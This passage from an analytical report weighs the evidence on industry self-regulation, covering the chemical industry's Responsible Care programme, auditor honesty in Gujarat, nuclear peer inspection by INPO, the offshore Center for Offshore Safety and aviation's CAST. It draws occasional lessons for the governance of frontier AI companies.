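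They then repeated the test with fixed effects, a method that removes stable differences between firms by comparing each firm with itself over time. The gap was no longer statistically significant. But this test could easily have missed a real effect, because it can estimate the effect of membership only from firms that joined or left after 1990, and there were few of them.

A third comparison also included the years before the programme. It is less exposed to selection effects, because most members had joined the trade association before Responsible Care existed and had to adopt the programme when it began. King and Lenox estimated that outsiders' yearly cuts in emissions sped up by about 12 percentage points after 1989, while members' cuts sped up by about one. When they counted plants instead of firms, members' cuts sped up by about 11 points and outsiders' by 19. The industry's total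 toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so the association could truthfully report a large improvement even though its members had not led it.

King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn the attention of activists and regulators towards non-members, giving them more reason to clean up. They also raise the possibility that members reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which would have made members look dirtier by comparison.

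*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, also addresses the possibility that firms that found it hard to cut pollution might have joined to learn from others. Their slow progress would then be weak evidence about the programme's effect. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger therefore looked for instrumental variables, factors that make a firm more likely to join but don't affect its pollution in any other way.

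If local regulators forced Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care would require less extra work, so the whole company would be more likely to join. Its plant in Louisiana would then become a member for reasons unrelated to pollution in Louisiana. The researchers focused on membership that arises in this way to separate the programme's effect from the traits of the plants in it. They also used firms' membership of the trade association before Responsible Care began.

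An early version of the study, which covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, found no reduction in pollution per employee. Several of its calculations showed members' toxic air pollution per employee rising by 7–9% relative to that of comparable outsiders. The version published in 2013 covered 3,278 plants and put the increase in members' total toxicity-weighted pollution at 15.9%. Average pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year at the time, so the increase was equivalent to losing roughly four years' progress.

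If Dow used what it learned in New Jersey to cut its pollution in Louisiana, the New Jersey regulations would affect Louisiana's pollution directly and the instrument would be invalid. But that error would make the programme look better than it was, so it can't explain why members appeared to do worse. The size of the increase is less certain, since it changed a good deal between versions. Both teams, using different methods and overlapping data, found that the early programme did not make its members cut pollution faster.

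### Did members have fewer accidents?

The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a much more favourable result for accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they matched safety regulators' records with data on 2,963 chemical plants from 1988 to 2001 and found 304 accidents that killed at least one worker or put at least three in hospital.

Members' plants had 1.59 of these accidents a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.12 at non-members' plants. But members tended to run larger and more hazardous operations. To separate the programme's effect from that of the type of firm that joined, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used another instrument, the share of a firm's toxic emissions that federal law classes as hazardous air pollutants. Firms with a high share had to install expensive controls anyway, so the pollution code added little to their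 costs and they were more likely to join. The controls, such as incinerators for waste gas, should do little to prevent falls or tank explosions.

The results below are estimates of how many accidents members' plants would have had with and without the programme.

| Accidents a year for every 100 member plants | With Responsible Care | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All serious accidents | 1.32 | 4.31 | −2.99 |
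| Process accidents and those involving breaches related to the codes | 0.95 | 6.70 | −5.75 |
| Fatal accidents | 0.50 | 1.10 | −0.60 |

On these figures, the programme prevented 69% of serious accidents at its members' plants. That would be remarkable for a scheme without inspectors, and there are reasons to doubt that the effect was so large. The first two differences are statistically significant only at the 10% level, a lenient standard, and the difference in fatal accidents is not significant. The table also implies that without the programme, process and code-related accidents would have been more common than all serious accidents, which is impossible because they are a subset of that total. The model's estimates of what would have happened without Responsible Care are evidently imprecise.

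Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also used the more conventional method of comparing members' plants with non-members' plants that had similar measurable characteristics. This gave an estimated reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or about 30%. Matching cannot correct for differences that the data don't record, such as how seriously managers took safety before joining. Still, both methods suggest that the programme reduced accidents, and even the smaller estimate implies savings of about $180 million a year.

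According to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, a programme might reduce accidents but not pollution because companies had more to gain from safety and could improve it more cheaply. A plant with fewer explosions has lower insurance costs and fewer lawsuits, whereas many of the listed toxic emissions were legal and cost the company nothing. Managers can also make a plant safer through audits, training and prompt repairs, which workers have good reason to support, but cutting emissions usually means buying new equipment or redesigning a process. An annual form that the chief executive has to sign, followed by a meeting with other chief executives, can plausibly make the chief executive think about safety, but it doesn't provide the money for new equipment.

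Data quality may also matter. Factories estimate and report their own emissions, so honest members could look worse than careless non-members. A death or the hospitalization of three workers is much harder to overlook.

If this explanation is right, a voluntary programme works best where firms already have good reasons to act and only need prompting. It will do less about harms that fall on outsiders and cost the firm nothing, which are the harms people most often want a programme to address.

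### Did the programme protect the industry's reputation?

The companies had set up Responsible Care to repair their reputation, and share prices are one way to judge whether it did. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), collected press reports of 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 in which workers were hurt or killed. They left out Bhopal because it was so extreme. For each accident, they measured how far the share prices of other companies with chemical operations differed from their expected values over the next five days. Their sample included 735 firms.

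Before Bhopal, an accident at one company lowered the share prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3% on average. Between Bhopal and the launch of Responsible Care, those firms lost about 1.1%, roughly as much as the company that had the accident typically lost. After the launch, the loss to other firms was negligible.

To account for selection, Barnett and King compared each firm with itself over time and adjusted for its likelihood of joining, which they estimated from its size, its focus on chemicals and the toxicity of its industry. The results held up. They also checked whether investors had forgotten about Bhopal, and found that the time since the disaster did not explain the change. Only about 4% of the observations predate Bhopal, however, so the evidence for the rise after the disaster is weaker than the evidence for the fall after 1989.

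Under the programme, accidents at members' plants did less damage to other companies, though members were no better protected than outsiders when another company had an accident. Barnett and King think the damage fell because accidents revealed less that was new. Members had already opened their plants to thousands of visits and told local officials about the risks. One city manager who toured an Exxon plant said he no longer had the same fears, though he did not expect the industry to be safe all the time.

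Outsiders also benefited from the programme's reputation, which is a problem for Potoski and Prakash's club theory. Lenox's *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* reached a similar conclusion from ten years of data on the industry. Firms seemed to take part to keep a generally useful institution going, and benefits reserved for members did not explain their participation. That makes sense for a company like Dow, which has so much at stake in the industry's reputation that it gains from improving it even if others contribute nothing. It also means that a scheme can survive for decades without requiring each member to justify its membership.

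If members really had fewer accidents, investors' calmer reaction was partly justified. But the pollution studies show that a programme can improve an industry's image without reducing its emissions. King and Lenox had warned of this, arguing that, unlike fishermen who share a lake and have to protect the fish, companies that share a reputation can protect it by influencing public opinion.

### Certification by outside auditors

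King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs penalties administered by well-informed outsiders. They contrasted the chemical companies with nuclear operators, whose peer inspectors are backed by a government regulator. When the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported the findings, the industry replied that they were out of date. Terry Yosie of the American Chemistry Council said a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and a new mandatory security programme included third-party checks.

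The industry had other reasons to change. Laws required only about 13% of the programme's content in its early years but about 75% of its codes and practices by 2000, so members could no longer credibly claim to be going well beyond their legal duties. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an article for the Tuck School of Business, King also credits his work with Lenox, citing a federal report that it played a direct role in improving the programme.

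Starting in 2005, the new rules required every member to have an outside auditor certify its management system. The association warned that it could remove companies that missed the deadline. Auditors inspected headquarters and a sample of plants. A company with 26 to 40 sites had to open at least six for inspection, and one with more than 40 had to open at least eight. Members chose their own auditing firms.

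This was close to what critics had asked for, and it gave researchers a second natural experiment. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna compared members' plants with other American chemical plants between 1995 and 2010, before and after certification became compulsory. To account for firms choosing whether to join, they predicted membership from the characteristics of a firm's other plants, as Gamper-Rabindran and Finger had done. Their 2019 paper, which von Knebel quotes, reported "no statistically discernible effect of third-party certification on facility emissions".

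This result doesn't rule out a small benefit, but it is evidence against expecting an audit to fix a weak programme. There are at least three possible reasons for it. The auditors certified a company's management system, and a factory can have excellent paperwork and still emit a great deal. Most of what the programme asked of members was by then also required of non-members, so members had less to do differently. The auditors may also have been too lenient, since the companies they inspected had chosen them and could choose someone else next time.

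### Does a hired auditor tell the truth?

The American data cannot show how honest the auditors were, because nobody rechecked their work. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan did recheck auditors' work in the Indian state of Gujarat, in a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator that covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

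Gujarat already required its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor each year. The auditor visited several times, measured pollution in the air and waste water, and sent a report to the regulator, which could fine a factory or close it. But the factory chose the auditor, negotiated the fee and paid it. Auditors risked losing the client if they reported a violation, and they could make up an acceptable number with little risk because the regulator rarely checked. Honest auditors were also more expensive because they actually took the measurements.

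The researchers left about half the factories under this system and changed the arrangements for the rest:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random, so a factory could no longer shop around.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover the cost of doing the job properly.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the measurements, often known as back-checks.
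- In the second year, they tied auditors' pay to how closely their figures matched the engineers'.

The engineers also measured chimney emissions at factories in the comparison group, so auditors' reports could be compared with actual emissions under both systems.

Under the old system, the reports were largely false. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the engineers' measurements put the figure at 59%. The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was in violation. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully when the factory wasn't paying them, so the improvement cannot be explained merely by better auditors.

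Factories under the new system also responded, cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the comparison group. This was a moderate fall, and most of it came from the worst polluters, as one would expect if managers feared the regulator. After an honest report, the regulator might warn a factory slightly over the limit but could close one far above it.

The central change was that factories no longer chose or paid their auditors. The experiment cannot show the effect of this change alone, because the researchers introduced it together with back-checks and better pay. Auditors who no longer depend on a client can still be lazy, and back-checks address that. Without decent fees, random assignment might only have replaced dishonest reports with careless ones.

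Under Responsible Care's certification scheme, companies hire and pay their own auditors, an arrangement that the Gujarat experiment removed. Signatories to the White House accord on AI are also due to hire their own external auditors. These auditors may still report honestly, since a large auditing firm has a reputation to protect and some clients want to hear bad news early. But Gujarat's auditors could lose their licences, and they still invented readings when the factory paid them and nobody checked their work.

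The remedy would also be harder to copy where there is less to measure. An engineer can put a probe in a chimney a few weeks after the auditor and check whether the two readings roughly agree. But two reviewers of a company's management system might honestly disagree, so a discrepancy would be poor evidence of cheating. Honest reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because they went to a regulator with the power to act on them. A trade association that receives such a report has to decide whether to expel a member that pays its dues.

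## Nuclear power: inspection by peers, and the attempt to copy it offshore

American nuclear operators went further than the chemical companies and built their own inspection system. On 28 March 1979, equipment failures and a poor emergency response led to a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. It was the worst commercial nuclear accident in American history, although *Trump has undermined the agency* (Nilsen, 2026) describes its effects on local people's health as very minor. Before the end of the year, the electricity companies that owned nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect each other's work.

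According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), every company that operated or was building a commercial nuclear plant in the United States had belonged to INPO continuously since 1979. Its 2007 budget was $81.6 million, about 27 times the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 revenue. It had about 360 staff, some on loan from member companies. Its board consisted of 14 utility executives, so it was governed by the companies it inspected.

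### Why each utility cared about the worst one

Like chemical companies after Bhopal, nuclear operators could all suffer for one company's accident. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* for this reason. Gallier (2026) reports in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* that Place, an INPO executive, still makes the same argument to companies new to the industry.

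Nuclear operators had more reason than chemical companies to act on this shared risk. There were only a few dozen of them, and they had sunk billions into plants that could not be used for anything else. Most sold electricity in a protected local market in 1979, so a utility that helped another run its reactor better was not helping a competitor.

The Price-Anderson Act also requires every nuclear operator to pay into a common fund after a major accident at any plant, once the responsible company's own insurance runs out, as Reddy explains in a blog post on insurance. This gives each company a direct financial interest in how the others behave.

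### How an evaluation works

INPO and its members jointly write the standards, which often go beyond what the law requires. About every two years, a team of 15 to 20 people visits each plant to see how well it meets the standards. The team includes reactor operators and other specialists from rival utilities, who know the work and may bring ideas back to their own plants. In 2006, members lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments of this kind.

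The visitors look at maintenance, engineering, training and radiation protection. They watch the control-room crew deal with emergencies in a simulator and judge how managers behave, for example whether they set high standards and welcome criticism.

At the end, the team presents the plant's strengths and weaknesses to the utility's chief executive, often adding impressions too subjective for the written report. The chief executive also receives a grade for the plant, from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced safety margin). The utility has to respond with specific corrections, and the next team checks whether they worked.

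The report is confidential, but Rees describes an annual closed meeting at which INPO's president showed the chief executives each plant's latest grade. An executive whose plant had a poor grade had to face the people whose companies would suffer if it had an accident.

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer that the utilities own collectively, also reviews INPO's findings for anything that could affect whether it can insure a plant. If a member ignores INPO, the institute can go to the utility's chief executive, then to its board, and finally suspend its membership. INPO had never suspended anyone by 2007, just as the chemical association had never expelled anyone in its first decade or so. But INPO warns that a suspended utility would find it harder to get insurance, which federal rules require operators to carry. In Potoski and Prakash's terms, INPO combines a good chance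 of catching a violation with a serious loss for the violator, and early Responsible Care lacked both.

### Peach Bottom

The best-known test of these powers involved Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. INPO's president, Zack Pate, recounted the history in a January 1988 letter. Austin (1988), then the utility's president, forwarded it to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

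| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO's team finds clear signs of decline and raises them with the chief executive |
| December 1985 | INPO returns early and gives the plant a 5 |
| April 1986 | Pate meets the utility's two top executives privately after an operating error |
| October 1986 | The grade improves slightly, to 4 |
| March 1987 | The NRC orders the plant to shut down after reports that operators slept on duty |
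| September 1987 | INPO gives the plant a 5 again |
| January 1988 | Pate writes to the committee of the utility's board that oversees its nuclear plants |

In the utility's own interviews, staff described even worse conduct than INPO had known about, including video games and rubber-band fights in the control room and one occasion when everybody in it was asleep. The company refused to let INPO see this material until Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts.

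Pate called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He blamed the company's leaders more than the operators. Several operators had lost their positions, but nobody at headquarters appeared to have been held responsible. He asked the company to send his letter to NEIL, the other utilities that owned shares in Peach Bottom, senior NRC officials and every board member. Austin told the NRC that the letter raised no new substantive issues, but accepted that the company's response had been inadequate. He resigned five days later.

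The case shows that INPO could identify a badly run plant and help to remove the person in charge. But its private warnings had failed for more than two years, and so had the NRC's milder ones. The plant closed because General Electric engineers, whom the utility had hired to make its operators more professional, reported the operators to the NRC after failing to get the utility's managers to act. By the time Pate wrote to the board, Peach Bottom had stood idle for nine months and the utility needed the NRC's permission to restart it. It is hard to know whether the letter would have had the same effect on a company whose plant was still making money.

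### Did nuclear plants become safer?

By INPO's figures, American plants improved enormously.

| | Early 1980s | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity produced, as a share of the maximum possible | 63% | More than 91% |
| Automatic emergency shutdowns a year at a typical plant | 6 | 0 |
| Workers' combined radiation dose | | About one-seventh of the 1980s level |
| Rate of industrial accidents among staff | | About one-seventh of the 1980s level |

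The improvement continued, according to the regulator's records. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), a paper by the NRC's executive director for its commissioners, reports that the yearly number of events that could have led to a serious accident fell by about 60% between 2000 and 2024. Emergency shutdowns since 2020 have been about half as frequent as in the first five years of the century, despite a slight recent increase.

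INPO probably deserves some of the credit. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) argue in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* that industry consortia have been key to improving safety in both nuclear power and aviation. But researchers can't measure INPO's contribution by comparing members with non-members, as they did for Responsible Care, because every American operator joined at the start. INPO's own grades can't be used to measure it either, because INPO has raised its standards over the years and the number of plants graded 1 or 2 has stayed roughly constant.

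Several other things changed at the same time. The NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and created a separate enforcement office. Operators gained decades of experience with the same reactors. Fewer companies came to own them, which let owners share specialists and successful methods among their plants. Some of those companies began to sell power in competitive markets, where a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. A 1,000-megawatt reactor produces about 2.5 million more megawatt-hours a year at 91% of its maximum output than at 63%, so owners had a strong reason to make their plants reliable even without INPO.

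King attributes the more recent gains to better maintenance, equipment changes and extra backup systems. NRC Commissioner Weaver, in *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, also credits the emergency equipment that plants installed after the 2011 Fukushima disaster. INPO may have helped companies make some of these changes, but that would not mean it caused the whole improvement.

Reliability is also an imperfect measure of safety, because a plant can keep its output high by putting off a shutdown that it needs.

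### Davis-Besse

In late 2001, the NRC wanted reactors like the one at Davis-Besse, in Ohio, to be inspected for cracks by the end of the year. The plant's owner persuaded the agency to let it run until February. In March 2002, workers found that boric acid in leaking cooling water had eaten a hole about six inches deep in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless-steel lining about a third of an inch thick held back the high-pressure water. If the lining had burst, the plant would have had to rely on its emergency cooling systems to prevent a meltdown.

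The acid had been corroding the metal for several years while NRC inspectors were stationed at the plant and INPO teams visited regularly. INPO wrote in 2007 that it had not given any plant a 5, its lowest grade, for over a decade, so Davis-Besse cannot have received one in the years just before the discovery. Neither INPO nor the NRC recognised how dangerous Davis-Besse had become, whereas at Peach Bottom INPO saw the danger but could not make the company act.

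INPO traced the corrosion partly to a weak safety culture, in which managers and staff did not put safety first. It told every American plant to study the case with its managers and to investigate unexplained conditions. In 2003 it began special visits to look for acid corrosion, although such leaks had caused trouble since the early 1980s. Peer inspectors share much of their training and experience with the people they inspect, which helps them understand a plant but may also lead them to accept the same things as normal.

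By 2007, INPO's peer inspectors were finding that plants increasingly caught this sort of damage before anything leaked. In 2026, King proposed that NRC inspectors spend less time on acid corrosion, partly because the industry's record had been good.

### Should the grades be secret?

INPO's members have agreed not to pass its reports to outsiders or use them for commercial advantage, and they try to keep the reports out of lawsuits. The main argument for secrecy is that it makes people more honest. A maintenance manager will probably tell a visiting expert more about a recurring fault if the conversation won't be reported in a newspaper or used in court. Secrecy may also make the inspectors more honest. If INPO published its grades, a 5 might close a plant, and the inspectors would be under great pressure to justify a 4 instead. Airlines protect their safety reports for similar reasons.

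The people who live near a plant have the most to lose from this arrangement. In January 1986, Peach Bottom's neighbours had no way of knowing that the industry's own inspectors had given the plant their worst grade. An anti-nuclear group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, tried to use freedom-of-information law to get INPO reports on safety incidents from the NRC. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold the reports, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally publish them. The judges worried that companies would otherwise share less with the government.

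Nobody has tested whether public grades would make INPO's inspections less candid. INPO's private ratings do, however, seem to distinguish between plants more finely than the NRC's public assessments. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*, the NRC put 90 of the country's 95 reactors in its top category for 2025. INPO sorts plants by how much attention they need, and Place told Gallier that just under 70% of those it monitors are in its least worrying group. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because INPO's includes some foreign plants.

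Publishing the grades might also achieve less than publishing crash ratings does for cars, because most households cannot choose which reactor supplies their electricity. INPO's grades go to people who can change how a plant is run, and the Peach Bottom case suggests that they work better when more of those people see them. The chief executive had known about the poor grades for two years before Pate involved the full board, the insurer and the co-owners. A rule that sent every grade of 5 to all of them at once would have made the report much harder for one executive to ignore, while still keeping it out of the newspapers.

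### How far do regulators rely on INPO?

INPO was never meant to replace the NRC, which licenses plants and can shut them down. In 1991, GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. In some cases, though, the NRC had not warned plants about a possible safety problem because INPO had already done so.

The NRC can read a plant's evaluation at the site, and INPO must make sure the NRC learns of any defect that the law requires a company to report. The NRC formally relies on INPO in one area, staff training. Federal rules require proper training for plant staff, and a board that INPO convenes decides whether each utility's training programmes are good enough. Three of the five people who hear each case come from outside the nuclear utilities, and the NRC reviews the process every year.

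The regulator is now cutting back its own inspections. Congress told the NRC in a 2024 law to be more efficient, and President Trump ordered it in May 2025 to reduce unnecessary burdens on reactor operators. The commissioners approved changes to inspections in March 2026. Together with other changes from 2025 and planned cuts in security inspections, these reduce routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. A typical site had been getting about 2,000 hours a year, so it will now get roughly 1,250. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) puts the cut in security inspections at about half. At least two NRC inspectors will still be based at every plant.

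The NRC did not justify these cuts by saying that INPO would take over the work. In its decision, recorded in *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026), it told staff to review its agreement with INPO only after a broader assessment due in December 2028, and allowed them to restore inspections if safety declines significantly. Place told Gallier that INPO's relationship with the NRC had not changed, but that the regulator gains confidence when it knows INPO is already working on a problem.

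In practice, INPO will do a larger share of the remaining inspection. Nilsen reports that critics fear this will allow more self-policing, and quotes an NRC employee who said of the agency's inspectors, "We have found stuff the plants did not find." The NRC is also losing experienced people. One of its commissioners told senators that 510 employees had left in 16 months and only 59 had joined, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. Peach Bottom suggests that a weaker NRC could also weaken INPO, because the utility's leaders ignored INPO until the NRC closed their plant.

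INPO faces a second difficulty with start-ups designing new kinds of reactors. Place said INPO had had little contact with some of them, many of which are developing very small reactors. They compete for investors and want to protect their designs, so INPO is having to negotiate confidentiality agreements before it can discuss safety with them. Some plan to build their first reactors under the Department of Energy's authority instead of an NRC licence, and INPO has not settled what its role with those reactors will be.

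Newcomers may also see INPO as a club for established companies. Devanney, a critic of the institute, argues that the big utilities control it and have little interest in welcoming competitors. He estimates that a plant's INPO dues are about as high as its liability insurance premium. A company with one small reactor may not be able to afford the dues.

### The attempt to copy INPO offshore

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people and caused the largest offshore oil spill in American history. The presidential commission investigating the disaster looked to INPO as a model. Insurance Journal's *White House Panel* (2010) reports that the commission's staff wanted an independent safety body that could audit companies, reward good ones and punish bad ones. The staff also warned against letting a lobby group such as the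 American Petroleum Institute (API) run it.

The oil industry created a safety body within months, but API ran it. API's board approved the Center for Offshore Safety in March 2011, and API and its members paid for it, according to SourceWatch's *Center for offshore safety*. Its first director had spent 40 years at Shell. INPO's inspectors also come from the industry they inspect, but INPO does no lobbying or publicity for nuclear power, because that would damage its credibility as an inspector. API lobbies for the oil industry in Washington, so bad news from its safety centre could weaken its case.

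The Center also has much less power over its members than INPO does. Its main tool is an audit, done by outside firms, of a company's safety management system (the written procedures for controlling hazards). These audits resemble the certification that Responsible Care introduced in 2005, which had no measurable effect on emissions. The Center doesn't grade individual rigs the way INPO grades plants, and a company that leaves can keep drilling.

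Both organisations publish combined figures for their industry or members and keep individual results private. This secrecy matters more offshore because the Center has no equivalent of INPO's meeting where chief executives see each other's grades. The Center's combined figures may show whether members as a group are having fewer accidents, but they can't identify a company that is getting worse or show whether the Center caused an improvement.

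In 2016 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, said the offshore industry still needed an independent safety organisation that did no lobbying. Their report suggested separating the Center from API and requiring every organisation in the industry to join, according to WorkBoat's *Offshore safety culture reform must go further*. API has presented the Center as part of a long record of improving safety standards. Delimatsis, Bijlmakers and Borowicz examine how API adapted after the spill, and how the new federal regulator endorsed its response even though investigators had questioned API's role in setting standards.

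Like nuclear utilities, oil companies had reason to care about each other's safety. After the spill, the government temporarily stopped deepwater drilling for everyone, which hurt careful companies too. But several other conditions that supported peer inspection in nuclear power were missing. A utility is solely responsible for its plant, whereas BP had hired Transocean for the rig and crew and Halliburton for the cementing. Inspecting one company would therefore have covered only part of the operation. Oil companies also compete for drilling rights and technology, and unlike the owner of a reactor, they can move to another country if one government shuts them out. The largest can pay for most accidents themselves, so insurers have less influence over them.

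The offshore regulator had also been weaker. In late 1991 API asked it to postpone a safety rule so that the industry could write its own standard, according to passages from the commission's report quoted in Oil Change International's *API is compromised says Deepwater report*. The regulator agreed and spent two years working on API's committee. The voluntary standard that API published in 1993 left out a key part of normal safety management and did not cover drilling rigs. A compulsory rule on safety management came only after the Deepwater Horizon sank.

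## Airlines: sharing safety data and agreeing on fixes

US airlines made their regulator a full partner, whereas the offshore oil companies put their safety centre inside their own lobby group. In the 30 months to January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents in which 841 people died, and the public was losing confidence in flying. A White House commission under Vice President Al Gore called for an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years. Airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) in 1997 and adopted the commission's goal.

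CAST's main government member is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and also runs air traffic control. Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part in CAST, described how it works in AeroSafety World (2007). Industry and government each supply one chair, and members send senior officials who can commit their organisations to specific actions. Unlike INPO, CAST does not inspect or grade anyone. It is strictly voluntary, but members expect each other to support decisions they have agreed on.

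An airline can turn down a particular fix, but the FAA discourages it from ignoring the problem. According to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety*, inspectors check whether an airline has considered the risks that CAST identified, and may watch it more closely if it hasn't.

### How CAST chooses a fix

CAST began with the three types of accident that caused the most deaths in aviation. One was controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground or water without realising the danger in time.

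A first team studied ten well-documented accidents of this type from several countries. It reconstructed each sequence of events and listed what people had done wrong or failed to do, sometimes including problems that the official reports had not stated explicitly. The team proposed remedies for each problem and estimated how effective they would be. By November 1998 it had 106 remedies.

A second team then assessed whether each remedy was technically possible, affordable, workable in daily operations and likely to be ready in time. It also considered whether the remedy needed a lengthy change in regulations and whether the public would accept it. This reduced the 106 remedies to eight projects, each with a plan stating who would do what, when and at what cost. One project was to install terrain warning systems, which compare an aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground and alert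 the crew while they can still climb.

As CAST moved on to other accident types, its projects began to compete for money. A permanent third team therefore weighted past accidents by severity and estimated how much of the total risk each project would remove. CAST expected its plan to cost $540 million over 13 years and to save more than $670 million a year once in place. It rejected expensive measures that would have added little safety.

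Members then have to check whether the fixes work. Because crashes are rare, they also look at alarms and close calls. An FAA programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) combines hundreds of thousands of reports from pilots and controllers with radar data from more than 120 million flights and onboard recordings from more than 32 million. For example, if terrain alarms keep sounding on the approach to one airport, analysts can spot the pattern even when no single airline has seen enough alarms to worry.

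### Why crews report their own mistakes

A flight recorder can show that an aircraft descended too early, but investigators may need the pilot to explain why. Pilots have a reason to keep quiet if the explanation could get them fired. James Higgins, an aviation scholar, argues in the University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025) that people might hesitate to report problems without guarantees of anonymity.

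Airlines collect safety reports from pilots through the Aviation Safety Action Program, which the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, describes in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). A committee from the airline's management, the union and the regulator decides whether to accept each report. Nobody can use an accepted report as grounds for discipline, and it is not made public. The programme protects people who make honest mistakes, but the committee rejects reports that involve gross negligence, apparent crimes, drug or alcohol abuse, or deliberate falsehoods.

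Pilots, controllers and mechanics can also report safety problems to a system that NASA has run since 1976. NASA neither employs airline pilots nor licenses them, so they can more easily trust it with reports of their own mistakes. Its experts look for urgent hazards, combine reports of the same event and remove identifying details before adding the reports to a public database. Federal rules bar the FAA from using the reports in enforcement actions.

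This protection also limits what accident investigators can see. Airlines' reports and flight data in ASIAS are confidential, and the NTSB can request information only about specific American airline accidents. The programme's board must approve each request and review whatever the NTSB wants to publish.

### How much safer did flying become?

By September 2007, according to Matthews, the risk of fatal accidents had fallen by 73%, just short of the 80% goal. The FAA claims an 83% fall between 1998 and 2008 and presents it as a result of CAST's work.

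CAST's own measurement team produced the 73% figure by estimating how much of the risk of the accidents from 1987 to 2000 the adopted fixes would remove. The estimate depends on the fixes working about as well as the team expected, so it cannot prove that they do.

Accident records do suggest a large improvement. The *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023), by the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), reports deaths on US airlines equivalent to 13.9 full planeloads over those 23 years, counting a crash that kills half the people on board as half a planeload. That is about 0.6 planeloads a year, far below the rate in the 30 months before CAST began. But CAST was founded after an exceptionally bad run, so some of the improvement would probably have happened by chance.

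NHTSA (2016), the American car-safety regulator, attributes the 83% fall to CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". In 1997 the FAA brought scheduled flights in many smaller planes under the rules for large airlines. In 2000 it made terrain warning systems compulsory on airliners, so their effect was not a purely voluntary achievement. The systems seem to have worked very well. AeroSafety World (2009) reported that, as of early 2009, no aircraft with a working system had ever had the type of accident it was designed to prevent.

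Researchers can't tell how much of the 83% is due to CAST because, as with INPO, virtually the whole American industry took part, leaving no good comparison group. China had also committed to 27 of CAST's fixes by 2007. Still, CAST's contribution is more plausible than a before-and-after comparison alone would suggest, because its members could trace particular accidents to particular problems and then deal with them.

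### The warnings before the Washington collision

CAST's next goal was to halve the remaining risk between 2010 and 2025. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on both aircraft. Several databases had contained warnings for years before the collision.

| Source | Period | Close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport |
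|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' protected reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 |
| Controllers' protected reports | January 2011 to August 2023 | 26 |
| Controllers' compulsory reports | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 |
| Reports to NASA | 1988 to 2024 | 33 |
| Army near-miss reports | October 2019 to February 2025 | 0 |
| ASIAS position data: within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 |
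| ASIAS position data: within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 85 |

The wider ASIAS count comes to about 13 encounters a day. Many were probably harmless, since pilots may pass fairly close to an aircraft they can see. But pilots had also described the danger. In April 2024, one told NASA that a cockpit alarm had sounded because of a helicopter about 300 feet below, and suggested better separation between landing aircraft and helicopters on the river.

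The FAA had no standard way to define or track such encounters and did not routinely combine its position data. Its rules required annual reviews of helicopter routes, but Homendy (2026) told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that investigators found no evidence of these reviews for Washington. The NTSB's finding of probable cause included the FAA's failure to review the routes and the available data. The FAA had drawn the helicopter route and ran the control tower, so acting on the warnings would have meant correcting its own work.

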